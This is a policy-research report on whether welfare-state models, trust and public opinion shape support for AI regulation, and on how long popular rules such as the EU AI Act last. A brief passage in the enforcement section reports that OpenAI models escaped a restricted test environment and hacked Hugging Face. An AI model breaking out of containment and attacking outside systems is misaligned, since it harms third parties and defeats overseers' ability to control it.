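*Welfare models and AI regulation* (Fel, Kozak and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt at this comparison. It compares university students in the United Kingdom and Poland, as examples of a liberal and a post-socialist welfare state. Students in the UK favoured decentralised rules that leave more to individuals, while students in Poland supported what the researchers call a balanced approach. The researchers conclude that each group's preferences match its country's welfare model. Age also affected how large a role students wanted the state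 to have.

The study appears to draw on a survey of 1,010 students in the UK and 1,088 in Poland, which *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence* (Kozak and Fel, 2024) describes in detail. The survey ran online in late 2023 and early 2024 and used a different sampling method in each country. In the UK, the research company Savanta drew on a panel of more than 150,000 students and matched the sample to national figures for gender, year of study and type of university. In Poland, participants recruited people they knew, and the researchers weighted the answers by the size of each participant's network. Friends often think alike, so part of the difference between the countries could come from the sampling methods.

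Many of the students in the UK also did not grow up there. Only 662 people in the whole survey gave their nationality as British, so at least 348 of the 1,010 students in the UK, or about a third, were foreign. Few of them can have formed their expectations of the state in Britain, and most foreign students cannot claim British benefits.

The students in the UK also trusted AI more. Kozak and Fel measured trust by adding up six ratings of how willing people were to let AI do things such as replace doctors or look after children, for a total between 6 and 30. The average was 14.0 in the UK and 11.6 in Poland. Students who were neither British nor Polish raised the UK average, scoring 15.9, compared with 12.8 for British students and 11.0 for Polish ones. Americans who trust AI systems want fewer rules for them, so students in the UK may prefer lighter regulation because they trust AI, whatever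 they think of the welfare state.

The researchers have given three different reasons for comparing Poland and the UK. In the 2025 paper, the reason is the type of welfare state. Kozak and Fel wanted to compare an English-speaking country with one where AI tools work less well in the local language, and noted that the UK also scores slightly higher on an index of digital development (80.9 against 77.8). Fel, Kozak and Di Maggio (2024), in *Religijność studentów a emocje wobec sztucznej inteligencji* (students' religiosity and emotions towards AI), chose them because Poland is strongly Catholic and Britain is more pluralist. All three reasons are sensible, but a comparison of only two countries can't separate the effects of these differences. The countries also differed in a fourth way, because EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, around the time of the survey, and it was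 going to apply in Poland but not in the UK.

The theory's prediction for Poland is also unclear. In *Mixed opinions*, Rae and Piotrowska describe contradictory research on whether Central and Eastern European countries, including Poland, have a distinct type of welfare state. The Polish students' preference for a "balanced approach" fits a mixed welfare state, but it gives the theory little support, because a preference for strict state control could have been explained as a habit left over from communism, and a preference for very little control as a reaction against it.

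Finally, few students have lost a job or lived on unemployment benefits. If welfare states affect people's views by making job loss more or less frightening, the effect would probably be hardest to see among students.

### Ten countries in 2019

A better source on the general public's views is a Eurobarometer survey from November 2019. Respondents chose how to finish the sentence "To ensure that Artificial Intelligence applications are developed in an ethical manner…". The options included "public policy intervention is needed" and a statement that the companies providing AI could deal with the issues themselves. Unlike most polls on AI, the survey made people choose between something close to state regulation and something close to industry self-regulation.

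Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI*, analysed the answers of 7,855 people in ten countries. Of these, 58% chose public intervention and 18% chose industry. The remaining 24% gave neither answer and probably include many people with no opinion.

The researchers examined "uncertainty avoidance", the degree to which people in a culture feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on it from 0 to 100. Among the ten countries, Denmark has the lowest score (23) and Poland the highest (93). People in high-scoring countries were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to if AI caused problems, and that it would be unclear who was responsible, for example after an accident with a self-driving car.

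These worries were related to people's choice of regulator. The table shows odds ratios comparing people who had each worry with people who did not.

| Worry about AI | Chose public intervention | Chose industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Unclear who is responsible | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Discrimination | 2.1 | 0.85 |

People who worried about having nobody to complain to were more likely to want the state to intervene and less likely to leave matters to companies. Those who worried about unclear responsibility were more likely to choose either the state or companies, which suggests they mainly wanted somebody to take charge.

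Wilczek and colleagues also controlled for each country's media system, because news coverage may shape opinions about AI. They sorted the ten countries into five pairs, four of which each fall within one welfare-state type. Austria and Germany are conservative, Denmark and Sweden social democratic, Ireland and the UK liberal, and Czechia and Poland post-socialist. The fifth pair, Italy and France, is mixed, since Italy is Southern European and France is usually counted as conservative. Wilczek and colleagues did not study welfare states, so the comparison by welfare-state type is this report's interpretation of their figures.

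Their paper gives odds ratios for each pair compared with Czechia and Poland, but not the share of people in each pair who gave each answer. The shares can be worked out from the published correlations:

share in a pair = overall share + r × s × √((1 − g) / g)

Here r is the correlation between living in that pair of countries and giving the answer, s is the standard deviation of the answer, and g is the pair's share of the sample. For public intervention in Czechia and Poland, r is −0.191, s is 0.493 and g is 0.186, so the share giving that answer is 0.584 − 0.191 × 0.493 × 2.09 = 0.387, or 39%. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

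| Countries (closest type) | Public intervention | Industry | Neither | Odds ratio, public intervention | Odds ratio, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Sweden (social democratic) | 69% | 8% | 22% | 2.5 | 0.8 (could be chance) |
| Italy, France (mixed) | 63% | 16% | 21% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Ireland, UK (liberal) | 62% | 22% | 17% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Austria, Germany (conservative) | 57% | 19% | 24% | 1.9 | 0.9 (could be chance) |
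| Czechia, Poland (post-socialist) | 39% | 25% | 36% | 1 | 1 |

Danes and Swedes showed the strongest support for public intervention and were by far the least willing to leave AI to companies. That fits the idea that people who are used to a large welfare state expect the state to manage AI as well. But Danes and Swedes are also among the Europeans who trust their governments most, and that trust would produce the same result.

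Among people who chose either public intervention or self-regulation, 74% in the liberal welfare states, Britain and Ireland, chose public intervention, almost the same as the 75% in Austria and Germany. The figure was 89% in Denmark and Sweden, 80% in Italy and France, and 60% in Czechia and Poland. Living in a liberal welfare state does not seem to have made people more inclined towards self-regulation, at least in 2019.

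Czechs and Poles were the least likely to choose public intervention, the opposite of what one would expect if communism had left people in the habit of relying on the state. This also fits poorly with the student survey, in which students in the UK seemed to want less from the state than students in Poland. Both results could be right, since students differ from the general public and the questions were different. More than a third of Czechs and Poles chose neither public intervention nor the alternative, so much of the gap may come from differences in how many people had an opinion.

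### Why one of the odds ratios misleads

Among the British and Irish, 22% chose industry, compared with 25% of Czechs and Poles. The odds ratio of 1.8 in the table seems to show that the British and Irish were much more likely to choose it because the regression also includes the uncertainty-avoidance score.

The odds ratio of 1.8 compares British and Irish people with hypothetical Czechs and Poles who have the same uncertainty-avoidance score. In reality, everyone in a country has the same score, which is 35 for Ireland and the UK and averages 82 for the other pair. Comparing the actual countries requires adding the effect of this 47-point difference back in. The regression estimates that each point raises the log odds of choosing industry by 0.016. The log odds ratio for Ireland and the UK is 0.609, so the combined effect is 0.609 − 47 × 0.016 = −0.14, an odds ratio of about 0.87. The British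 and Irish were therefore slightly less likely to choose industry than Czechs and Poles of the same age, education and politics.

The 0.016 estimate is shaky. The regression gives each pair of countries its own starting level, so it estimates the score's effect only from differences within pairs. Ireland and the UK have identical scores. Austria and Germany differ by 5 points, Denmark and Sweden by 6, Italy and France by 11, and Czechia and Poland by 19. Most of the information therefore comes from comparing Czechs with Poles, and the regression extrapolates from that comparison across the 47 points that separate them from the British and Irish.

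The odds ratios for public intervention do not have this problem, since the score has almost no effect on that answer. Adding the score back in leaves them all between 1.9 and 2.6.

The regression also weakens all the comparisons between countries by treating the 7,855 respondents as independent, although people in the same country resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the variance of a country-level estimate by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of respondents per country and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries. With m = 785 and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is 8.8, so the standard errors should be about three times as large. Both the effect of uncertainty avoidance on choosing industry and the odds ratio of 1.8 would then be indistinguishable from chance.

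The finding of low support for public intervention in Czechia and Poland would probably hold after this correction. With a ρ of 0.01, country-specific factors move a typical country about 5 points from the average, whereas support in Czechia and Poland was 18 to 31 points lower than in the other country pairs.

### Newer surveys

The answers date from three years before ChatGPT, when many respondents had hardly thought about AI. More recent Eurobarometer surveys have asked different questions, so they can't directly update these results.

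For *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025), Eurobarometer surveyed 26,319 people across all 27 EU member states in February and March 2025. The Lisbon Council's *Public Authorities Priorities Related to Digital Technologies* reports that 83% of them thought it important for public authorities to shape the development of AI and other digital technologies so that they respect people's rights and values. Respondents could hold this view and still want companies to do most of this shaping.

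The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that, when the 2026 edition offered a choice, 80% of Europeans agreed that AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints, while 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. In Belgium, a conservative welfare state, the figures were 80% and 18%. About 5% of Europeans gave neither answer, compared with 24% in the ten countries in 2019, so more people may have an opinion now. But the 2026 question measured demand for regulation and did not cover who should regulate, so it cannot show whether Danes still differ from Czechs on the choice of regulator.

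The same survey could be useful for studying trust, though. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents thought their digital rights were well protected in the EU, up from 44% a year earlier. Researchers with access to individual responses could check whether these people are more or less likely than others to want AI carefully regulated.

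Polls that include countries outside the EU suggest that people in liberal welfare states want AI regulated at least as much as people elsewhere do. In Britain, Australia and the United States, the share of people who put effective regulation ahead of free development was near or above the highest share among the seven EU countries in YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*. One would expect this if good welfare benefits make people less afraid of AI.

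People in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States are more negative about AI than people in five Western European countries, according to YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*. Only the four English-speaking countries are liberal welfare states. Their publics may be more negative because they have weaker benefits or because they share much of the same media, and this survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

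### The same divides in eight countries

A study led by Florian Stoeckel found that the pattern of worry about jobs hardly differs between countries. If the welfare state affected how threatened people feel, the pattern should differ. According to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, YouGov asked more than 11,000 adults in the UK, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Hungary and Poland in spring 2025 what generative AI means for their job security. On average, a third saw it as an opportunity, a third as a threat, and a third as both.

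Stoeckel emphasises that similar groups felt threatened across countries despite large differences in wages, labour markets and welfare systems. In most countries, women were more likely than men to see a threat, and in every country, people over 30 were more likely to see one than younger people. People who identify as working class also tended to see a threat more often. In the UK, 58% of them did, compared with 32% of those who consider themselves middle or upper class. The biggest divide was between people who use generative AI and people who do not. In the UK, 48% of non-users saw a threat, compared with 21% of users.

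This is evidence against a strong effect of the welfare state on who feels threatened, but the welfare state could still affect how large the gaps between groups are. In Hungary, 29% of non-users and 16% of users saw a threat, an odds ratio of about 2.1, compared with 3.5 in the UK. The sample also lacks a clearly social democratic country, the type where benefits should reassure people most. The Netherlands falls between that type and the conservative one.

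The age pattern may not be stable either. In a European Commission survey of 18 member states from spring 2026, younger, poorer and less educated people were the most afraid of losing work to AI (The Next Web, 2026). Younger people may have become more worried within a year, or the two surveys may have measured different things.

Most importantly, the Exeter study concerns worry about jobs, not regulation. A welfare state could affect which policies people want without affecting how much they worry. The OECD data suggest this, because fear of being replaced by AI is associated with a smaller increase in demand for benefits in countries that already spend a lot on social protection. Nobody has published a similar test for AI rules.

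### How many countries it would take

None of these studies covers enough countries to separate the effect of welfare-state type from the effects of trust, national income and EU membership. A study of n countries has only n − 1 independent differences between countries to work with. Estimating the effect of a trait such as average trust uses one of them, and a five-type classification uses four, because the researcher has to compare four of the types with the fifth.

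| Survey | Countries | Differences available | Differences needed for welfare-state type, trust, income and EU membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the UK and Poland | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Eurobarometer data, 2019 | 10 | 9 | 6, since all ten countries were in the EU |
| Exeter study | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| CRONOS-3 panel | 11 | 10 | 7 |

The student survey falls short by three. The others seem to have just enough, but a regression that uses six of seven differences can fit almost any pattern, including one produced by chance.

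The count is also too high, because traits that always occur together cannot be separated, however many differences there are. The UK is the only liberal country in both the Exeter study and the CRONOS-3 panel, and in the Exeter study it is also the only country outside the EU. In the 2019 data, both social democratic countries are rich and trusting, while both post-socialist countries are poorer and less trusting. Separating trust from welfare-state type would require a Nordic country whose citizens distrust the state, or a post-socialist country where trust is as high as in Denmark.

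Comparing more countries would help, but few are available. Since the UK left the EU in 2020, Ireland has been the only member state usually classed as liberal, so newer Eurobarometer surveys provide little evidence about that type. Kiss and Rosa-García's study of democracy and acceptance of AI covered 47 countries, enough to add a measure of how individualist each culture is, and their result held. But most of those countries fall outside the usual types of welfare state.

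Researchers could learn more from the 2019 data. The survey was part of the EU's regular autumn Eurobarometer, which covered all 28 countries then in the EU and normally also asks people whether they trust their government and whether they have trouble paying bills. If those answers are available for the same respondents, researchers could test within each country whether trust and economic security predict the choice between public intervention and industry. The small number of countries matters much less for that analysis.

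Comparing workers within Denmark or Sweden could test whether unemployment benefits reduce demand for restrictions on AI. In both countries, workers choose whether to join an unemployment insurance fund that pays earnings-related benefits, so some have much better protection than others who live under the same government and read the same newspapers. If benefits reduce demand for restrictions, insured workers should want fewer of them than uninsured workers in similar jobs. People who fear for their jobs have more reason to buy insurance, but this would bias the comparison toward insured workers wanting more restrictions, so a finding that they want fewer would be fairly convincing.

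## How long public support can sustain AI rules

In June 2026, the EU postponed the main duties in its AI Act by a year or more, although 80% of Europeans had said in that year's Eurobarometer that AI development should be carefully regulated. Such majorities matter for safety only if they help keep rules in force. A government that dislikes a rule rarely has to repeal it, because it can delay the start date or understaff the enforcers, and both attract much less attention.

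Political scientists have several explanations for why some popular policies last and others don't. They developed these explanations by studying pensions, taxes and company law, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

### Support that moves no votes

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote. Suppose that 80% of voters favour an AI rule and 20% oppose it, but only 1% of the supporters would switch parties over it, compared with 5% of the opponents. A party that scraps the rule would then lose 0.8% of the electorate and gain 1%, so it would gain votes overall even though most voters favour the rule.

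In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of hostile takeover rules in four countries, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention, and lost much of that advantage once voters took notice.

Surveys on AI measure people's opinions and sometimes how strongly they hold them, but seldom whether AI would change their vote. The limited evidence suggests it would change few votes. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI than would sign a petition about it, even though signing takes very little effort. In the seven-country choice experiment, people rated the best-liked proposals only slightly higher than the least-liked, a difference that would lead few people to change parties.

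### Rules that create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on what people later want from government. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson argued that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped because the programmes had created large groups who depended on them. Pensioners, for example, know what they receive and what a cut would cost them, and organisations remind them of it.

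Rules for companies create weaker feedback. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traced what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but Congress later opened new ones because no group had much reason to defend a simple tax code. Airline deregulation lasted because it reshaped the industry and firms built their businesses around it.

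Most AI rules look more like the tax reform. A job applicant will probably never learn that the AI Act made the software that ranked her fairer, so she is unlikely to defend the law. Firms that sell testing and certification, companies that have already paid to comply, and the regulators themselves are more likely to defend it. Postponing the duties weakens all these groups and penalises the companies that prepared on time.

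The right to complain could lead some people to defend AI rules, because those who have used it may resist losing it. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, complaints from individuals will be essential to effective enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file one. The surveys can't yet show whether people who have complained defend the rules, because hardly anyone has used the right.

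### Opinion that moves against policy

Support for more regulation may also fall because governments have supplied it. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article on American spending preferences. His model is:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy a person wants, P is the amount already in place, and R is how much more the person asks for. When a government adds policy, R falls even if P* stays the same.

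Polls that ask whether AI rules are too strict may make a law look more vulnerable than it is. In a hypothetical example, the strictness people want is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the current law stands at 3, so 70% want stricter rules. Parliament then raises the law to 6, and 60% now want weaker rules, although nobody has changed their mind. Opponents could present this as a backlash. But if they proposed a return to 3, 55% would vote to keep the new law, because everyone whose preferred level is above 4.5 is closer to 6 than to 3.

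The large majorities for "more regulation" in Britain and the United States are therefore partly a result of how little regulation there is, and will probably shrink if either country passes a strict law. The AI Act seems to have caused little reaction so far, but this is weak evidence because the duties that companies complain about most have yet to apply.

### Organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. AI rules cost a small number of developers money and benefit each member of a large public slightly.

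When the European Commission consulted on AI rules in 2020, businesses favoured looser rules than NGOs, unions and research institutes did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. In June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter against the European Parliament's version of the AI Act.

Opinion surveys don't measure lobbying, but they do show who would have to organise against it. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours binding AI rules, describes a poll of 1,928 UK adults. The people who expected AI to harm them most also felt least able to influence how it is governed. They included older people, people without higher education and people with little digital confidence.

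Lobbying doesn't always succeed, but existing policy usually stays in place. In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy and found that when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Other researchers dispute their conclusion that ordinary citizens have almost no independent influence, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues. The bias towards the status quo is less controversial, and it makes a first AI law harder to pass and an existing one harder to repeal.

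### What the EU postponed and what it added

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

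The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes changes to the AI Act. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act.

Other changes made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU also cut the extra time that providers of existing systems had to make AI-generated content identifiable, from six months to three.

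The ban followed a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make such images. Salience explains the contrast fairly well, since people could picture the victims of the images but few had heard of the duties that the same law postponed.

The case for delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, so businesses wanted them before the duties began. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and the extended deadline that August. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

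Most voters did not notice the technical committees' work, but the committees' lateness gave lawmakers a respectable reason to postpone duties that most of the public wanted. The evidence here does not show that anyone delayed the standards on purpose. The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament's negotiators pressed for fixed dates, which the final law contains.

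It's debatable how much the changes have weakened the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because Brussels has only delayed the rules. If so, most of the original law is intact and will start late. But pressure to weaken it further remains. Several groups in Parliament, from the liberals to the far right, complained that the simplification didn't go far enough. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027 and Poland a parliament that autumn, both before the first postponed duties apply.

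### The slow naming of enforcers

Every EU member state had to name its AI enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both required authorities, twelve were partway there and six had named none, according to a tracker from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, but governments have faced few consequences so far.

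Trust doesn't explain which countries were slow. These are the six EU countries for which an earlier section gave Pew's figures:

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew, 2025) | Authorities named by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | Partly |
| Hungary | 56% | Both |
| Spain | 55% | Partly |
| Poland | 53% | Partly |
| Italy | 37% | Both |
| Greece | 22% | None |

Hungary also shows how a count of named authorities can make a country's enforcement look stronger than it is. It gave market surveillance to a government minister, so the enforcer changes with the government. Sources disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the nine, under a law in force since August 2025. But a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report on a missing Danish route for complaints, said that Denmark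 had not named a national supervisor. Perhaps the 2025 law covers only some of the Act's rules.

Poland is the best-documented case of a regulator being cut back before it opens. In September 2025, the Ministry of Digital Affairs planned an independent commission with its own bureau of 100 staff, at a cost of 448 million złoty over ten years. According to interface's policy brief *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), the finance ministry objected to the expense, and the government dropped the separate bureau and cut the ten-year budget by 38%, to about 278 million złoty. The Ministry of Digital Affairs now runs the commission's support staff. Króliński (2026) points out in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that the commission is supposed to be independent of that ministry.

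Voters had no obvious occasion to object to this arrangement, and few are likely to have known about it. But it could affect trust. If people's trust in government to regulate AI depends on which party is in power, as it seems to in the United States, they may judge a regulator inside a ministry by their opinion of the minister. *Poland's new AI enforcement powers take effect* (Poland 24, 2026) reports that the Polish commission's procedures for complaints, inspections and penalties took effect on 28 October 2026.

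The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff the week before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

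The unit's first difficult case came early, in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it's unclear whether the Commission could intervene. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, so incidents can evidently create some pressure to enforce rules as well as to write them.

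### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that July. By December 2025 it had proposed no bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. The promise remained unfulfilled at the end of 2026.

Lack of public support can't explain the missing bill. In the poll that Parker describes, 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until proved safe, even if this slows things down, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. People tend to agree with statements like these, so the true figures are probably lower, but they would have to be much lower to change this conclusion.

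Voters' priorities and organised interests explain it better. No large group of voters seems to have made its support conditional on the bill, while the government wanted investment from the companies the bill would bind. The public apparently suspects the government of favouring these companies, since 84% worried that it would put the technology sector's needs first when regulating AI.

### The United States

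In Washington, the main fight has been over whether states may keep their own AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Polls may have helped, but state laws also had organised defenders. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who sponsored the amendment to remove it, represents Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. This looks like policy feedback, because state officials and groups such as musicians stood to lose laws that states had already passed.

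In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a lasting override would need Congress or the courts.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office, and Congress voted on neither the order nor its revocation.

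In June 2026, Trump issued his own order on powerful models. It called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026).

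The Trump administration had set out to loosen AI rules, so this change counts against simple forecasts based on party or ideology. It also doesn't look like a response to public opinion, because polls had shown support for regulation for years without this effect. Since the arrangement depends on an order and on officials' discretion, the next president could end it as quickly as Trump ended Biden's.

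### Votes on data centres

US voters have decided directly on data centres, an issue close to AI. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 ballot measures proposing various restrictions on data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). Opponents of data centres won almost all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

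These votes have real consequences, including lost tax revenue and building work, so they are harder to dismiss than survey answers. A ballot measure also removes the problem of salience. Since it covers a single question, even people who would never choose a senator based on AI policy can register their view.

But the opponents' stated motives were utility bills, water use and air pollution, not AI safety. A company could meet all of these objections by paying for its own power plant and cooling its servers differently, without making its models any safer. Some voters may also have been worried about AI itself and opposed the data centre because it was the only part of AI they could vote on, but the results don't show how many. The places that voted were not typical, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

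The measures show how opposition becomes effective when the burdens are local. Residents knew what they stood to lose, could identify the project responsible and could settle the matter by vote. Supporters of rules on dangerous models have none of these advantages.

### Whether popular rules last longer

Lundgren and Tallberg argue in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules that match people's preferences are more likely to be trusted and to "endure politically". They infer that government-led, internationally coordinated rules that put safety first will be more sustainable than company self-regulation that puts innovation first.

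The study questioned people once, in December 2025, and didn't follow any rule over time, so its data don't test how long public support can sustain AI rules. The works it cites, such as Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), deal largely with legitimacy and compliance rather than how long rules last. A person can obey a rule and think it fair, yet hardly notice when a government drops it.

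The record since then fits the claim only in part. By their account, the EU's approach comes closest to what people want and the American one is furthest from it. The EU postponed the main duties in its AI rules within seven months of the survey, but it didn't repeal them, and the United States moved towards more government control of powerful models in the same period. Both facts are consistent with the claim, but also with the view that security officials and hacking incidents drove American policy and that public opinion had little to do with it.

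To test fairly whether public support sustains rules, researchers would need to measure how well each of many rules matched public opinion when lawmakers passed it, and record how long each lasted. They would also have to account for cost to industry, because rules that cost companies more attract more lobbying. There are too few AI rules for this yet, so environmental or financial regulation would be better to study.

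I expect popularity to protect a rule most when an attack on it is visible, as it was in the Senate's vote on state AI laws but not in the Polish regulator's budget.

### The rules that distrust endangers most

Research on climate taxes suggests that trust in government mainly helps people accept sacrifices. If so, distrust should threaten rules that demand sacrifices people notice. Few AI rules do so yet. The nearest case is probably the 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's two best models were unavailable. A survey of the people who relied on them would have been a good test of whether distrustful users turned against the policy first.

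Distrust should also threaten rules that leave a lot to an agency's judgement, because outsiders can check a simple prohibition more easily.

| Rule | How much it leaves to officials' judgement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans on particular uses | Little | In force since February 2025; the EU added to them in December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | A lot | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
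| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | A lot | Enforceable since August 2026, by a small staff |
| US access to models before release | Nearly everything | Officially voluntary, with the details unpublished |
| Local limits on data centres | Little | Voters backed nearly all of them in November 2026 |

The simple prohibitions have done better than the rules that need judgement. Distrust is one possible reason, but perhaps not the main one. The bans cover practices that few reputable companies defend, so they cost industry little and lobbyists have less reason to fight them, whereas the high-risk duties affect thousands of businesses. Simple rules also don't need technical standards, and the other rules were delayed because those standards were missing.

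The pattern is still awkward for AI safety. Deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release takes expert judgement, often on information that the company wants to keep secret. An agency with that job needs a lot of public confidence, but most Americans do not have much confidence in their government on AI. Publishing the criteria and results of evaluations would give sceptical people something to check, but the American framework publishes neither.

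### Distrust of companies as a source of support

Distrust of AI companies may sustain support for AI rules more reliably than trust in any particular government. People who distrust the companies have a reason to want outside control whatever they think of the government, and the companies can't easily win them over. In Pew's American polls, the share who lacked confidence in companies stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans and Democrats switched places on whether the government could regulate AI.

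Events could strengthen public support for AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where accidents have moved opinion sharply, as the Fukushima disaster did in 2011. An AI accident with identifiable victims could make regulation a voting issue for people who now only agree with it in surveys. The ban that followed the Grok scandal is a small example. However, attention tends to fade after an accident, so a law passed in response still needs someone to defend it later.

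In Aghion and colleagues' model, a distrustful society keeps its many rules even though corrupt officials apply them. Distrust in that model threatens the quality of regulation more than its survival. If the same holds for AI, a law could stay in force for decades without making any AI system safer.

Distrust of companies may not reliably sustain support for AI rules. Americans' distrust of companies has become partisan, so it may not stay steady, and surveys disagree on whether people who distrust companies want more regulation. Public support also hasn't yet been enough to produce a bill in Britain, where 51% of people don't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest and almost everyone wants independent regulation.
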